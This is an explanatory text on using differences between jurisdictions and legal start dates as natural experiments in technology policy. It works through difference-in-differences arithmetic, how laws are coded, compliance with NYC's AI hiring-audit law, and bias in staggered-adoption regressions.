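# Comparing jurisdictions and legal timing as natural experiments in technology policy

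## How a difference between laws becomes evidence

Governments often write different rules for the same technology, or similar rules that take effect on different dates. Since May 2018, for example, websites that track visitors in the European Union have needed a legal ground for doing so, such as the visitor's consent, while the United States has had no general federal law requiring one. Researchers use such differences to estimate a law's effects, such as how much tracking it prevented or how many users it drove away. They compare people or places that the law covers with others that it does not. Most of these studies compare jurisdictions, which are territories with their own law-making power, such as cities, US states, countries or the European Union.

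An effect is the difference between what happens with a cause and what would have happened without it. The effect of a privacy law on French websites in 2019, for example, is the difference between those websites under the law and the same websites that year without it. Only one of these two outcomes can ever be observed. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference" and described two ways around it. One is to assume that a unit, such as a website or a room, would not have changed without the cause. Someone who flicks a light switch assumes that the room would have stayed dark otherwise, because it was dark a moment earlier. This works unless the light was already flickering. The other is to estimate the average effect across many units, some exposed to the cause and some not, instead of the effect on a single unit. Holland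 stressed that both depend on assumptions that researchers usually cannot test.

### Why the two obvious comparisons fail

The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), took effect on 25 May 2018. In *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking*, Miller, Lukic and Skiera (2024) counted the trackers on 294 websites from May 2017 to December 2019. Trackers are third-party software that collects data about visitors, often across many sites. They classed 67 of the websites as EU websites because these had an EU country domain or got most of their traffic from inside the EU. The EU websites averaged 16.6 trackers before the law took effect and 22.8 after.

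Tracking was growing nearly everywhere, so the rise of more than a third between those two numbers does not show that the GDPR increased tracking. On the other 227 websites, the average more than doubled, from 9.3 to 19.4. A before-and-after comparison attributes every change after a law's start date to the law, so it gives the right answer only if nothing would have changed without it.

Comparing the two groups only after the law is also misleading. EU sites then carried 3.4 more trackers than the others, which again makes the GDPR look like a cause of tracking, but the gap before the law was 7.3. A comparison of two countries on one date attributes to the law the effects of every other difference between them, including their incomes and advertising markets. According to *Difference-in-Differences Designs* (Baker, Callaway and colleagues, 2025), a guide for applied researchers, such a comparison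 is valid only if the law was as good as randomly assigned across places.

### The two-group formula

Combining the two comparisons avoids many of the problems each has alone. This is possible in a natural experiment, where events outside the researcher's control, such as a new law, expose some people or places to a change and not others. The people or places the law applies to are the treated group. Researchers use a comparison group to estimate what would have happened without the law. When the groups are territories, they are called treated and comparison jurisdictions.

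Researchers usually want to know the average effect on the treated, which is the mean difference the law made to the places or people it applied to. This doesn't establish what the same law would do in the comparison jurisdictions. It also depends on how the average is weighted. Baker and colleagues use the example of the 2014 expansion of Medicaid, the US public insurance programme, in some states. They estimate 0.1 more deaths per 100,000 adults in the first year when they count every county equally, but 2.6 fewer when they weight counties by population. The first figure is the effect for the average county, and the second is the effect for the average adult. A study of web trackers involves the same choice between the average website and the average visit.

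Let T₀ and T₁ be the treated group's average outcome before and after the law starts, and C₀ and C₁ the same for the comparison group. Let T₁* be the average the treated group would have reached after the start date without the law, which nobody observes. Then:

effect = T₁ − T₁*

Parallel trends is the assumption that, without the law, both groups would have changed by the same amount. It supplies the missing number:

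T₁* = T₀ + (C₁ − C₀)

Putting the second line into the first gives the difference-in-differences formula, the change over time in the treated group minus the change over the same time in the comparison group:

effect = (T₁ − T₀) − (C₁ − C₀)

In a hypothetical example, a privacy law takes effect in one country but not in its neighbour, and researchers count trackers per website in both.

| Invented figures | Before | After | Change |
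|---|---|---|---|
| Websites where the law starts | 40 | 30 | −10 |
| Websites where it does not | 36 | 34 | −2 |
| Gap between the two | 4 | −4 | −8 |

Without the law, the treated websites would have gone from 40 trackers to 38, matching the neighbour's fall of 2. They went to 30, so the estimated effect of the law is −8. The before-and-after change of −10 is too large because two of those trackers would have disappeared anyway. The difference of −4 between the two groups after the law is too small because the treated websites started with four more trackers than the others.

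The same arithmetic on the GDPR figures gives 6.2 minus 10.1, or −3.9. This implies that without the law, EU websites would have carried about 26.7 trackers on average instead of 22.8, so the law cut tracking by about 15%. Both simple comparisons had the wrong sign. Every estimate shows a reduction, but its size is much less certain. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from −7.1 to −0.8. Miller and colleagues also get −5.3 with a technique that builds a closer-matching comparison group, and only about −1 in a much larger sample of 29,735 websites.

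In practice researchers rarely do this by hand. They run a two-way fixed effects regression, which has a separate constant for every unit and every period. With two groups and two periods it returns exactly the same number, as Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2023), in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, show, along with a measure of uncertainty. (That equivalence can break down when places adopt laws at different dates.)

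### What has to be true

The parallel trends assumption allows EU websites to carry more trackers than others, permanently and for any reason, because the subtraction removes a constant gap. Roth and colleagues describe a simple case where the assumption holds: each unit has its own fixed level, all units share the same ups and downs, and any remaining variation is unrelated to which units get the law. In that case, the assumption still holds if a parliament legislates because tracking is high, but not if it legislates because tracking is about to rise faster than elsewhere, since the formula would mix that rise into the effect of the law.

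The GDPR estimate depends heavily on this assumption. The comparison websites began with far fewer trackers and added them much faster. If they were catching up for reasons unrelated to Europe, the formula would count the catching-up as a success of the law. Miller and colleagues checked the months before May 2018, ran placebo tests, and concluded that parallel trends probably holds. Such checks are useful but indirect, because the assumption concerns what would have happened after May 2018 without the law. Roth and colleagues add that tests for different trends beforehand often have low statistical power, so a study can pass one and still be wrong.

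The estimate also depends on whether "the same amount" means the same number of trackers or the same percentage, because trends that are parallel in one are generally not parallel in the other. Suppose that without the GDPR, the number of trackers on EU websites would have grown by 109%, as it did elsewhere. It would then have reached almost 35, and the law would have removed about 12 trackers, three times the headline estimate. Miller and colleagues reran their analysis on the logarithm of the number of trackers, which compares proportional changes, and found a drop of 0.49, or roughly 39%, against 15% in the main analysis. Researchers can't tell from the data which version of the assumption is right, so the choice needs an argument about how tracking grows.

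Other laws can distort the comparison too. Miller and colleagues used data only through December 2019 because a California privacy law took effect the next month, and its effects might have been confused with the GDPR's.

Standard accounts, such as *MSE-Optimal Difference-in-Differences Estimator* (2026), add two assumptions to parallel trends. One, which economists call "no anticipation", is that nobody reacts to the law before it starts. The formula treats T₀ as the level without the law, but legislatures usually announce laws long before they start, and firms may act early. In the invented example, suppose websites had already cut their trackers from 40 to 37 in the months before the start date to prepare for the law. A researcher who used 37 as the baseline would calculate (30 − 37) − (34 − 36) = −5 and miss part of the effect.

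Piccininni, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Stensrud (2025), in *Refining the Notion of No Anticipation in Difference-in-Differences Studies*, argue that the usual mathematical statement of the no-anticipation assumption doesn't capture what worries researchers. Taken literally, it means only that the future does not affect the past, which is trivially true. Researchers worry about the effect of the decision to adopt a policy, which people can know about and act on before the policy operates. Their example is a study of Pennsylvania, which found signs that insurers changed their premiums before the federal government had approved the state's Medicaid expansion. Estimating the full effect of a decision to legislate therefore requires a baseline from before the decision became known. Baker and colleagues similarly say that treatment begins with the announcement if the announcement already changes outcomes.

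For the GDPR, Miller and colleagues dropped March to June 2018 from the data and got an estimate of −4.5, slightly larger than their main result. This check accounts for last-minute compliance but not for firms that prepared earlier, because the EU adopted the regulation in 2016 and the data begin in May 2017.

Early reaction is also hard to tell apart from a failure of parallel trends. If the two groups diverge before a law starts, the cause may be preparation for the law, trends that were never parallel, or both, as *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (2026) sets out. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026), posts and users on one of the websites studied seemed to start rising before the intervention date, which could mean an early reaction or some other event.

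The remaining assumption is that the law does not affect the comparison group. When one jurisdiction's law changes outcomes in another, the effect is called a spillover. Miller and colleagues concede that some websites outside the EU may have cut back their trackers to avoid any risk of a GDPR fine. If the law caused the neighbour's fall from 36 to 34 in the invented example, the true effect would be −10, not −8. Spillovers are common in technology regulation because the same firms often operate on both sides of the border.

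### How a natural experiment differs from a randomised one

In a randomised experiment, the researcher assigns treatment by lottery. This makes the groups comparable on average, even in ways nobody has measured, and the researcher knows every unit's probability of treatment. The parallel trends assumption has no such guarantee. Baker and colleagues describe it as a restriction on how outcomes would have moved without the treatment, and it can easily fail when policymakers choose their own treatment.

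Writers disagree about how close a natural experiment comes to a randomised one. Titiunik (2020), in *Natural Experiments*, finds three uses of the term. Some writers reserve it for real lotteries run by someone other than the researcher, as when Texas state senators drew lots after the 2002 election to determine whether their first term would last two years or four. Others apply it to treatments that arrive "as if" at random, or to almost any comparison of treated and untreated groups. Titiunik rejects the "as if" language and defines a natural experiment as a study in which the researcher neither designs the assignment nor knows its probabilities, and an outside factor makes it uncertain who gets the treatment. On this view, natural and randomised experiments differ in kind, not degree. Laws, for example, are not assigned at random, since US states that restrict abortion are more likely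 to be conservative.

Drawing start dates by lottery would make early and late adopters comparable, but it would not stop people from reacting before their date arrived. Athey and Imbens (2018) make this distinction in *Design-based Analysis in Difference-In-Differences Settings with Staggered Adoption*.

Large technology platforms run randomised experiments all the time but seldom disclose them, and *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) describes how little access outside researchers have had. Platform experiments also cannot randomly assign laws to countries, so researchers studying the effects of laws mostly have to rely on the variation that legislatures, regulators and courts produce.

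### The variation that technology law supplies

Four kinds of variation come up again and again:

- Staggered state laws. By the count in *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026), 25 US states had active age-verification laws in January 2026, and they had not all started on the same date.
- A sudden national ban. At the end of March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and ChatGPT went offline in Italy for about four weeks while neighbouring countries kept it.
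- A cutoff in a statute. The state age-verification laws cover commercial websites on which more than about a third of the content is sexual material harmful to minors, according to *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026), so two similar sites on either side of that line have different duties.
- A firm that treats users differently by location. The GDPR binds a website based outside the EU when it handles the data of users in the EU, but not when it handles other people's, so an American news site may ask for consent from a reader in Paris and not from one in Chicago.

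The formula above suits staggered laws and sudden bans because they change something on a known date in one place and not in another. A cutoff or a difference by location can also support a comparison on a single date. Two websites just above and just below the one-third cutoff, or two visitors to the same page from different places, may be far more alike than two countries are.

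## Turning a law into a measured treatment

To use the difference-in-differences formula, a researcher has to decide who a law covers and when it starts, but the text of the law often leaves both unclear. Researchers in legal epidemiology, the study of how laws affect health, have developed procedures for deciding both, and most of these carry over to technology law. Weber-Fares, Cochlin and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence and Natural Language Processing in Legal Epidemiology Studies*, describe four stages: choosing which laws, places and years to include; collecting the legal texts; coding them (turning their wording into values a statistical program can use); and checking the result.

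### Similar laws that are not the same treatment

Many US states have broad privacy laws, which give residents rights over the data businesses hold about them. ITIF, a think tank that wants a single federal law instead, compares 21 of the state laws in *The State of Privacy*. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology firms, counts 23 because Louisiana and Vermont have since passed laws.

The number of privacy laws depends on how researchers code them. Florida has one, but ITIF leaves it out of its count because the law covers only companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. That makes sense in a study of small online shops, but Florida probably belongs in the treated group in a study of the largest platforms.

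Researchers also have to work out which firms each law binds. Most of the laws apply only to firms that handle data on more than a set number of residents, or that earn a set share of their revenue from selling data. Texas, Nebraska and Minnesota exempt small businesses. A firm's head office location is a poor guide to which laws bind it. Solove (2026) points out in *Understanding the Patchwork of U.S. State Consumer Privacy Laws* that all the laws reach out-of-state firms that do business in the state or collect data about its residents. It is usually better to code what a firm does with the data of each state's residents than to assign the whole firm to one state.

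A law's coverage can also change while the law remains in force. On 1 January 2027, the threshold for coverage under Delaware's privacy law will fall from 35,000 consumers whose data a firm handles to 10,000, according to the law firm Wiley's *State Privacy Patchwork Expands Again* (2026). A firm that handles the data of 20,000 Delaware consumers will come under the law that day, but a variable that records only whether Delaware has a privacy law will not change.

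The laws also differ in what they require. This table uses ITIF's comparison to code four provisions in five states, with 1 for present and 0 for absent:

| State | Consent needed before using sensitive data | One setting to refuse all covered data sharing | Right to refuse profiling for major decisions | Risk assessments | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| California | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
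| Virginia | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Alabama | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Utah | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The simplest option is to code each state as having a privacy law or not. All five states with laws then get the same value, and the estimate is the average effect of those laws. If Utah's law has no effect and Colorado's has a large one, that average doesn't describe either law.

A score captures some of the differences in strength between laws, but it treats every provision as equally important. California and Virginia, for example, both score 3 with different provisions. A regression on the score also assumes that going from 0 to 2 has the same effect as going from 2 to 4. This score ignores penalties, whose maximum ranges from $5,000 per violation in Connecticut to $25,000 for repeat violations in Maryland.

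Coding each provision separately avoids these problems, but states tend to adopt the provisions together. Nineteen of the 21 states both let people correct their data and limit profiling, while Iowa and Utah do neither. Unless the two provisions took effect on different dates, as they may have in California, a regression can't separate their effects. A researcher can still pick the provision most closely tied to the outcome. For a study of web trackers, that might be the single setting to refuse all data sharing, which 12 states require firms to honour.

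Another approach is to exclude states that passed several laws close together. *Variations in Nurse Practitioner full practice authority in the United States* counts a state as treated only if it passed one significant law on nurses' powers, with no other such law in the four years before or the two years after. This separates the effect of one law from the effects of others, but it discards states that legislate in small steps. The same rule for privacy laws would probably exclude several states, since Connecticut, Delaware, Maryland and New Hampshire all amended theirs in 2026.

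The definition of treatment can determine a study's result. *Evaluating economic and health-system associations of a national public health legal framework*, a study of a broad Chinese health law, tried several definitions and found that the estimated associations changed with the definition. Choosing the main definition before looking at the outcomes, and then reporting the alternatives, makes it harder to pick the definition with the best-looking result.

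### How two coders check each other

Reading a statute takes judgment, so two people may code it differently. In *Impact of State Stroke Systems of Care Laws on Stroke Outcomes*, two legal analysts separately searched the laws of all 50 states and Washington, DC for each year from 2002 to 2018. For every state and year, each analyst marked 19 provisions as "required", "required with exceptions", "authorized" or "silent". They then compared their records and resolved the differences. Under *Protocol for creating a dataset of U.S. state alcohol-related firearm laws 2000–2022*, a supervising attorney makes the final coding decisions, and coders keep notes on ambiguous passages.

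Double coding takes a lot of work, and some teams do it only for a sample. For *Multilevel legal approaches to obesity prevention*, three reviewers divided up 4,199 state bills but all coded the same 25 statutes as a test. They mostly agreed and used the few differences to tighten their rules on laws about walking and cycling paths. By contrast, the two coders for *The Creation of a Systematic Framework to Assess Dog Laws* agreed so unevenly in pilot tests that both coded every law in full.

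Percentage agreement between coders can be misleading when most laws lack a provision. Two coders who guessed at random, each marking the provision absent 90% of the time, would still agree on about 82% of the laws (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The dog-law researchers therefore also used Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance agreement and suits data with many absences.

Two coders can also agree and both be wrong, especially if neither found the relevant section. Teams of lawyers at the US Department of Labor spend more than six months compiling a comparison of state unemployment insurance laws. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested AI tools on 1,647 yes-or-no questions based on that comparison. Two commercial tools answered 58% and 64% correctly, and a specialised tool from Stanford answered 83%. Many of the Stanford tool's apparent errors were correct answers based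 on provisions that the government's lawyers had missed, including self-employment programmes in five states. After correcting the answer key, the researchers put its accuracy at 92%. They didn't check the commercial tools' errors in the same way, so those scores may be too low.

Published studies often say little about how they turned laws into data. Weber-Fares and colleagues cite a 2024 review of 177 studies of the effects of laws, in which 8% gave no source for their legal data and 40% relied entirely on secondary websites.

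### Choosing the start date

A law can have several plausible start dates. New York City's Local Law 144, for example, requires employers to publish bias audits of some hiring software. A council member sponsored it in early 2020, and the city enacted it in late 2021. The agency in charge delayed it twice before it took effect in July 2023, and enforcement began after that.

Studies usually date a law from when it takes effect, but that date can be hard to establish. The stroke study used the date of the regulations when a state's law depended on them. Weber-Fares and colleagues describe a study of drug laws and overdose deaths whose critics argued that errors, including wrong effective dates, undermined its main conclusions. Relying on a list of enacted laws can easily lead to the same mistake, because the list may include laws that are not yet in force. CCIA's 23 states include Louisiana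 and Oklahoma, whose laws start on 1 January 2027, and Alabama, whose law starts on 1 May.

Suppose a privacy law passes at the start of year 2, takes effect at the start of year 3 and leads to its first fine at the start of year 4. It removes eight trackers per website from the day it takes effect, and nothing else changes in either group. The estimate depends on which date the researcher uses:

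| Start date used (invented figures) | Years counted as "before" | Years counted as "after" | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage | 1 | 2, 3, 4 | −5.3 |
| Effective date | 1, 2 | 3, 4 | −8 |
| First fine | 1, 2, 3 | 4 | −5.3 |

Starting the treatment period at a law's passage dilutes the estimate because it counts a year without any effect as treated. Starting it at the first fine also dilutes the estimate, because the baseline then includes a year in which firms were already complying. Starting it when the bill was first proposed would usually be worse than starting it at passage, because most firms have little reason to prepare for a bill that may fail.

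Even measuring from the effective date underestimates the effect if firms act early. If websites had already removed three trackers in year 2, the estimate would be −6.5. Researchers can instead run an event study, which estimates a separate effect for each year relative to a year before anyone reacted. Here the estimates would be −3, −8 and −8, showing both the early reaction and the full effect.

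First enforcement matters most when firms expect no penalty for waiting. All 21 state privacy laws have some form of cure period, during which a firm can fix a violation before facing a penalty. Ten states guarantee one. Colorado did too until the end of 2024, but since then its attorney general has been able to decide whether to offer it. The change gave firms that had planned to comply only after a warning a new reason to act, although the law had been in force for some time.

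Courts can also suspend a law. A federal judge blocked Texas's age-verification law for pornographic websites on 31 August 2023, the day before it was due to take effect, and a few weeks later an appeals court let the state enforce it. A researcher who used 1 September as the start date would count the weeks when the law was blocked as treatment. Coding the law as off during those weeks is more accurate, but some firms may have complied anyway because they had already built age checks or expected the state to win.

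### The law on the books and the law in practice

Even a correctly coded and dated law may change little. Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion in New York City to get an independent bias audit every year. They must post a summary of the results on their websites and tell applicants that they use the tool. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races, or how highly it scores them. The maximum penalty is $1,500 per violation per day.

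*Null Compliance* (2024) reports how often job seekers could see any sign of this. The researchers trained 155 Cornell University students to act as applicants. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, the students searched for audit reports and notices from 391 employers drawn at random from a list made up mostly of firms that hire Cornell graduates. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The researchers then checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers to ask about anything the search had missed.

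They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers that had jobs open in New York City at the time, 14 had posted a report and 12 a notice.

These numbers do not show that the other employers broke the law, because it applies to a tool only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human judgment. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it override other conclusions. Two employers can use the same software and have different duties, depending on how their recruiters use its score. Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, and outsiders can't see how they decided. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' letter, 23 said that it did not.

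The researchers use the term "null compliance" for cases where nobody outside the employer can tell whether a missing report is a violation. They list seven possible explanations. The employer may not use such a tool, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may have sent its notices by email, or put its report somewhere hard to find. It may also have paid for an audit and kept the results private, which would break the law.

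The number of reports found also depends on who looks. The researchers' pilot search had found reports from 14 employers within a month of the law's start. *NYC AI Audit Law*, a report by the journalist Fleischer-Black dated 13 September, found results from only five companies. The city keeps no central register. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) searched for hundreds of hours and had found 44 reports covering 116 audits by November 2024, with audits from only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Some employers or auditors had replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address, so a researcher who started late would have missed the earlier versions.

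The reports that employers do publish may not be typical either. Each gives impact ratios, which divide a group's selection or scoring rate by the rate of the most favoured group. Only nine of the 386 ratios in *Null Compliance* were below 0.8, a common warning sign of discrimination. But in interviews for a related study, auditors said some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. If employers mainly publish favourable results, the published ratios can't show whether the law reduced discrimination.

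Weak enforcement gives employers less reason to comply. The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations in the same cases. The department has testified that it was not an expert in AI or discrimination and got no new money for the work.

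The gap between one violation and 17 is also a problem for measuring compliance. Researchers who relied on the city's enforcement records would have concluded that nearly all 32 companies obeyed the law. Enforcement of a single law can also vary, as it does among the national authorities that apply the GDPR.

### The dilution formula

When only some of those covered comply, a comparison between jurisdictions estimates the intention-to-treat effect, which is the effect of being covered by a law, whether or not anyone complied. If the law changes nothing for those who don't comply, this is an average of the effect on compliers and zero for everyone else:

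intention-to-treat effect = share complying × effect on compliers

Suppose, as an invented example, that publishing an audit leads an employer to narrow the gap between the selection rates of men and women by 20 percentage points. Because only 18 of 391 employers (4.6%) complied, the average effect across all 391 would be 0.046 × 20, or about 0.9 points. A study of all 391 would find that the law had almost no effect, even though it had a large effect on the few that complied.

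An effect this small is also hard to detect. The sample a study needs grows with the inverse square of the effect, so detecting an effect of 0.9 points instead of 20 takes roughly 470 times as many observations, if the data are equally noisy. If a study finds no significant effect, the rule may therefore not work, or few employers may have followed it.

The 4.6% is only an illustration. *Null Compliance* deliberately gives no compliance rate, because nobody knows how many of the employers used a tool the law covers. If only 100 of them did, 18% complied, and the average effect among covered employers would be 3.6 points. The average over all 391 would still be 0.9 points. The same arithmetic applies when a privacy study codes every firm in Texas as treated although the law exempts small ones, and when users get around a rule.

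Dividing the intention-to-treat effect by the share of firms that complied gives the effect on compliers, here 0.92 ÷ 0.046 = 20. This works only if the share counts just the firms that complied because of the law. Some might have published audits anyway, to protect their reputation or because they were unsure whether the law applied to them. The calculation also fails if the law changes the behaviour of firms that appear not to comply. One employer told the researchers that it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but, because of the law, not for jobs in New York City. It had no audit to publish, so counting audit reports would miss the law's effect on it.

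## Comparing places that adopt similar laws at different dates

In September 2002 California enacted the first US law requiring companies to tell customers when someone had gained unauthorised access to their personal data. By 2018 every other state had a similar law. When several jurisdictions adopt similar laws at different dates, economists call it staggered adoption. It gives researchers many law changes to study instead of one, so a local event in a single state is less likely to drive the result. Late adopters also provide a comparison group in the early years, before their own laws take effect, even if every state eventually passes a law.

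The usual tool for such data has been the two-way fixed effects regression. For state g in period t it is:

Y(g,t) = α(g) + γ(t) + β × D(g,t) + ε(g,t)

Y is the outcome, α is a constant for each state, and γ is a constant for each period. D is 1 if the state has the law in that period and 0 if not, and ε is the unexplained remainder. Researchers interpret β as the average effect on the treated. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille (2021), in *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, report that 26 of 100 highly cited articles from the *American Economic Review* used at least one regression of this kind.

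### How the regression can get the sign wrong

In this invented example, two states adopt the same law one period apart. Without it, both would have stayed at 10.

| Invented figures | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early state (law from period 2) | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Late state (law from period 3) | 10 | 10 | 8 |

The law lowers the outcome by 2 in the early state in period 2, by 8 in the early state in period 3, and by 2 in the late state in period 3. The average effect is −4.

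The regression returns +1, which would suggest that the law raises the outcome. With two states and three periods, β is the average of two difference-in-differences comparisons:

- Early state against late state, periods 1 to 2: (8 − 10) − (10 − 10) = −2
- Late state against early state, periods 2 to 3: (8 − 10) − (2 − 8) = +4

The first comparison is sound, because the late state has no law in either period. In the second, which economists call a "forbidden comparison", the early state has the law in both periods. The regression uses the early state as a comparison because its legal status doesn't change, but its outcome falls by 6 as the effect of its law grows. The formula treats that fall as what would have happened in the late state without a law. Since the late state's outcome fell by only 2, its law appears to have raised the outcome by 4.

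Parallel trends holds in this example, but the regression fails because it also assumes that the law has the same effect in every state and period. If the early state had stayed at 8 in period 3, the second comparison would have given (8 − 10) − (8 − 8) = −2, and the regression would have given the right answer.

De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille (2020), in *Two-way fixed effects estimators with heterogeneous treatment effects*, work out the general rule. Under parallel trends, β is a weighted sum of the law's effects in every state and period where it applies. The weights add up to 1, but some can be negative. When every state has the same number of observations, each weight is proportional to:

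1 − (share of periods in which this state has the law) − (share of states with the law in this period) + (share of all state-periods with the law)

For the early state this gives 1 − 2/3 − 1/2 + 1/2 = 1/3 in period 2 and 1 − 2/3 − 1 + 1/2 = −1/6 in period 3. For the late state in period 3 it gives 1 − 1/3 − 1 + 1/2 = 1/6. Dividing each by their sum, 1/3, gives weights of 1, −1/2 and 1/2:

β = 1 × (−2) − 1/2 × (−8) + 1/2 × (−2) = +1

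Negative weights go to states that have had the law for a long time, in periods when most other states have it too. The regression can therefore subtract a law's long-run effects instead of adding them.

### Repairing the comparison

The economist Andrew Goodman-Bacon showed that when states adopt a law at different dates, β is a weighted average of all the possible two-group comparisons in which one group adopts the law and the other's status stays the same. Some compare adopters with states that never adopt or have not adopted yet, and others, the forbidden comparisons, compare them with states that already have the law. Researchers can use the decomposition to see how much weight the forbidden comparisons carry and whether their estimates differ from those of the sound ones.

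This decomposition does not correct the estimate. Its weights are never negative, so finding only positive weights does not show that the estimate is sound. These weights apply to comparisons, whereas the negative weights in the previous formula apply to the law's effects.

A method by Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna replaces the single β with a separate effect for each adoption group (the states that adopt on the same date) in each period:

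effect(group, period) = change in the group since the period before it adopted − change in the comparison group over the same time

The comparison group contains only states that never adopt, or those that have not adopted by that period. In the example, this gives −2 for the early state in period 2 but no estimate for period 3, because both states have a law by then. With a third state that never adopts and stays at 10, the early state's effect in period 3 is (2 − 10) − (10 − 10) = −8, and the late state's is (8 − 10) − (10 − 10) = −2. Adding the third state also improves the old regression's estimate, but only to −2, because the regression now gives the −8 a weight of zero.

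The researcher then has to average the separate effects, and there is more than one reasonable way to do it. Ulloa-Pérez, Bair and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Evaluation of Difference in Differences Methods for Staggered Adoption Interventions*, set out the weights that several newer methods use. Applied to the example, they give three answers:

- Counting every state-period with the law equally gives −4.
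- Averaging within each state first and then across states gives (−5 − 2) / 2 = −3.5.
- Averaging by time since adoption gives (−2 − 8) / 2 = −5.

All three are correct averages of the same effects, so a study should say which one it reports.

Another repair is to stack panels. The researcher builds a separate dataset for each adoption date, containing the states that adopt then and the states that have no law at any point in a chosen window. All the datasets go into one regression, with a separate constant for each state and each period within each dataset. If the window covers the period before adoption and the period of adoption, the first dataset compares the early state with the other two over periods 1 and 2. The second compares the late state with the third state over periods 2 and 3, and leaves out the early state. Both comparisons give −2. Finding the −8 requires a longer window,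 in which the late state can't serve as a comparison. A study of age-verification laws, covered in a later section, uses this design.

These fixes still rely on the usual difference-in-differences assumptions, including parallel trends, so it matters why states adopt laws when they do. A later section discusses those reasons.

### When the old regression is still acceptable

The old regression is fine if all the treated states adopt on the same date, or if the law's effect is the same everywhere and doesn't change over time. The second condition rarely holds for a law that firms take years to comply with.

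A weaker condition is enough to keep the estimate from having the wrong sign. All the weights are positive if, for every state and period with the law, the share of periods in which that state has the law plus the share of states that have it in that period is at most 1. If the law lowers the outcome everywhere, the regression then can't show that it raises it. The condition usually requires many states to remain without the law through the end of the data, and researchers sometimes drop the last periods to get closer to meeting it. The size of the estimate can still be wrong, as in the three-state example, where the regression gives −2 instead of −4.

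Lal (2025), in *When can we get away with using the two-way fixed effects regression?*, proposes testing whether the effect follows the same path after adoption in every adoption group. If it does, the event-study form of the regression estimates the effects correctly. In the two-state example, it correctly gives −2 for the first period and −8 for the second, because the late state's first-period effect matches the early state's. The single-number regression still returns +1, so a researcher who wants to report one β also has to check that the effect is constant over time. Lal provides a separate test for this.

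Newer methods usually give less precise results because they discard data or estimate more quantities. Lal cites a large re-analysis of political science papers in which the newer methods rarely overturned the original conclusions, but their estimates had considerably larger variance. Another study that Lal cites found that most of these methods would often miss effects of realistic size in comparisons of US states.

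### What recent simulations found

*A Fixed-Effects Causal Forest for Staggered Adoption* (2026) tested the old regression and the newer methods on simulated data with a known effect. All of them were about right when the effect was the same for everyone. When early adopters gained more than late ones, the old regression had a bias of about −1.25, similar in size to the true effect, and none of its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value. The Callaway–Sant'Anna method stayed close to the true value.

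The error was much smaller in a simulation in Ghose Chowdhury's *Beyond the Illusion of Power* (2026). The old regression's estimate was about 0.02 standard deviations too low, when the true average effect was between 0.23 and 0.30. Two newer methods gave identical, unbiased estimates. Early adopters in these data gained twice as much as late ones, but each unit's effect stayed constant after adoption. Forbidden comparisons don't bias the estimate under that condition, so the error came only from how the regression weighted the effects. The size of the error depends on how the effects change after adoption, and neither simulation shows how large it is in real data about a law.

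Ghose Chowdhury's newer methods first looked worse than they were, partly because the simulation compared their estimates with the late adopters' effect of 0.2 instead of the average effect across all adopters. Anyone who compares estimators can make the same mistake.

The newer methods are also less reliable when few places adopt. Ulloa-Pérez and colleagues tested four of them on simulated data with 30, 50 or 100 clusters, groups whose members all adopt together. With 30 clusters, the 95% confidence intervals were generally too narrow. For one method, the intervals contained the true effect for a given group and period only 60% to 85% of the time. Adding clusters helped, but adding people to the same clusters did not reliably reduce the bias. In a study of state laws, each state is a cluster, so there are at most 51, including Washington, DC, even if the data cover millions of people. *Improved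 Inference for CSDID Using the Cluster Jackknife* (2026) proposes better confidence intervals for the Callaway–Sant'Anna method, based on re-estimating the effect with one cluster left out at a time.

### Breach notification laws and data breaches

Legislators expected breach notification laws to work in two ways. People who learn that their data has leaked can protect themselves, for example by watching their accounts for fraud. Companies that fear having to announce a breach may invest more in security. Researchers have looked for effects on breaches, identity theft and companies' security practices.

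Vaaler and Greenwood (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, studied breaches in all 50 states and Washington, DC from 2005 to 2019, using reports collected by the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a non-profit. They used two-way fixed effects regressions to estimate the laws' effect on the number of breaches in each state and year, and on the logarithm of the number of records exposed. Neither changed significantly after a law took effect. The result was the same for breaches by outside hackers, for breaches caused inside the firm, and for laws that let individuals sue.

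Vaaler and Greenwood call these "precisely estimated nulls", but the estimates are less precise than that. The estimate for the number of breaches is −0.039 with a standard error of 0.117, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 24% fewer breaches to 21% more. For records, the interval runs from about 71% fewer to more than four times as many. They treat any effect smaller than 36% of a standard deviation as no meaningful difference. By that standard, a law that cut exposed records by 80% would count as having no meaningful effect.

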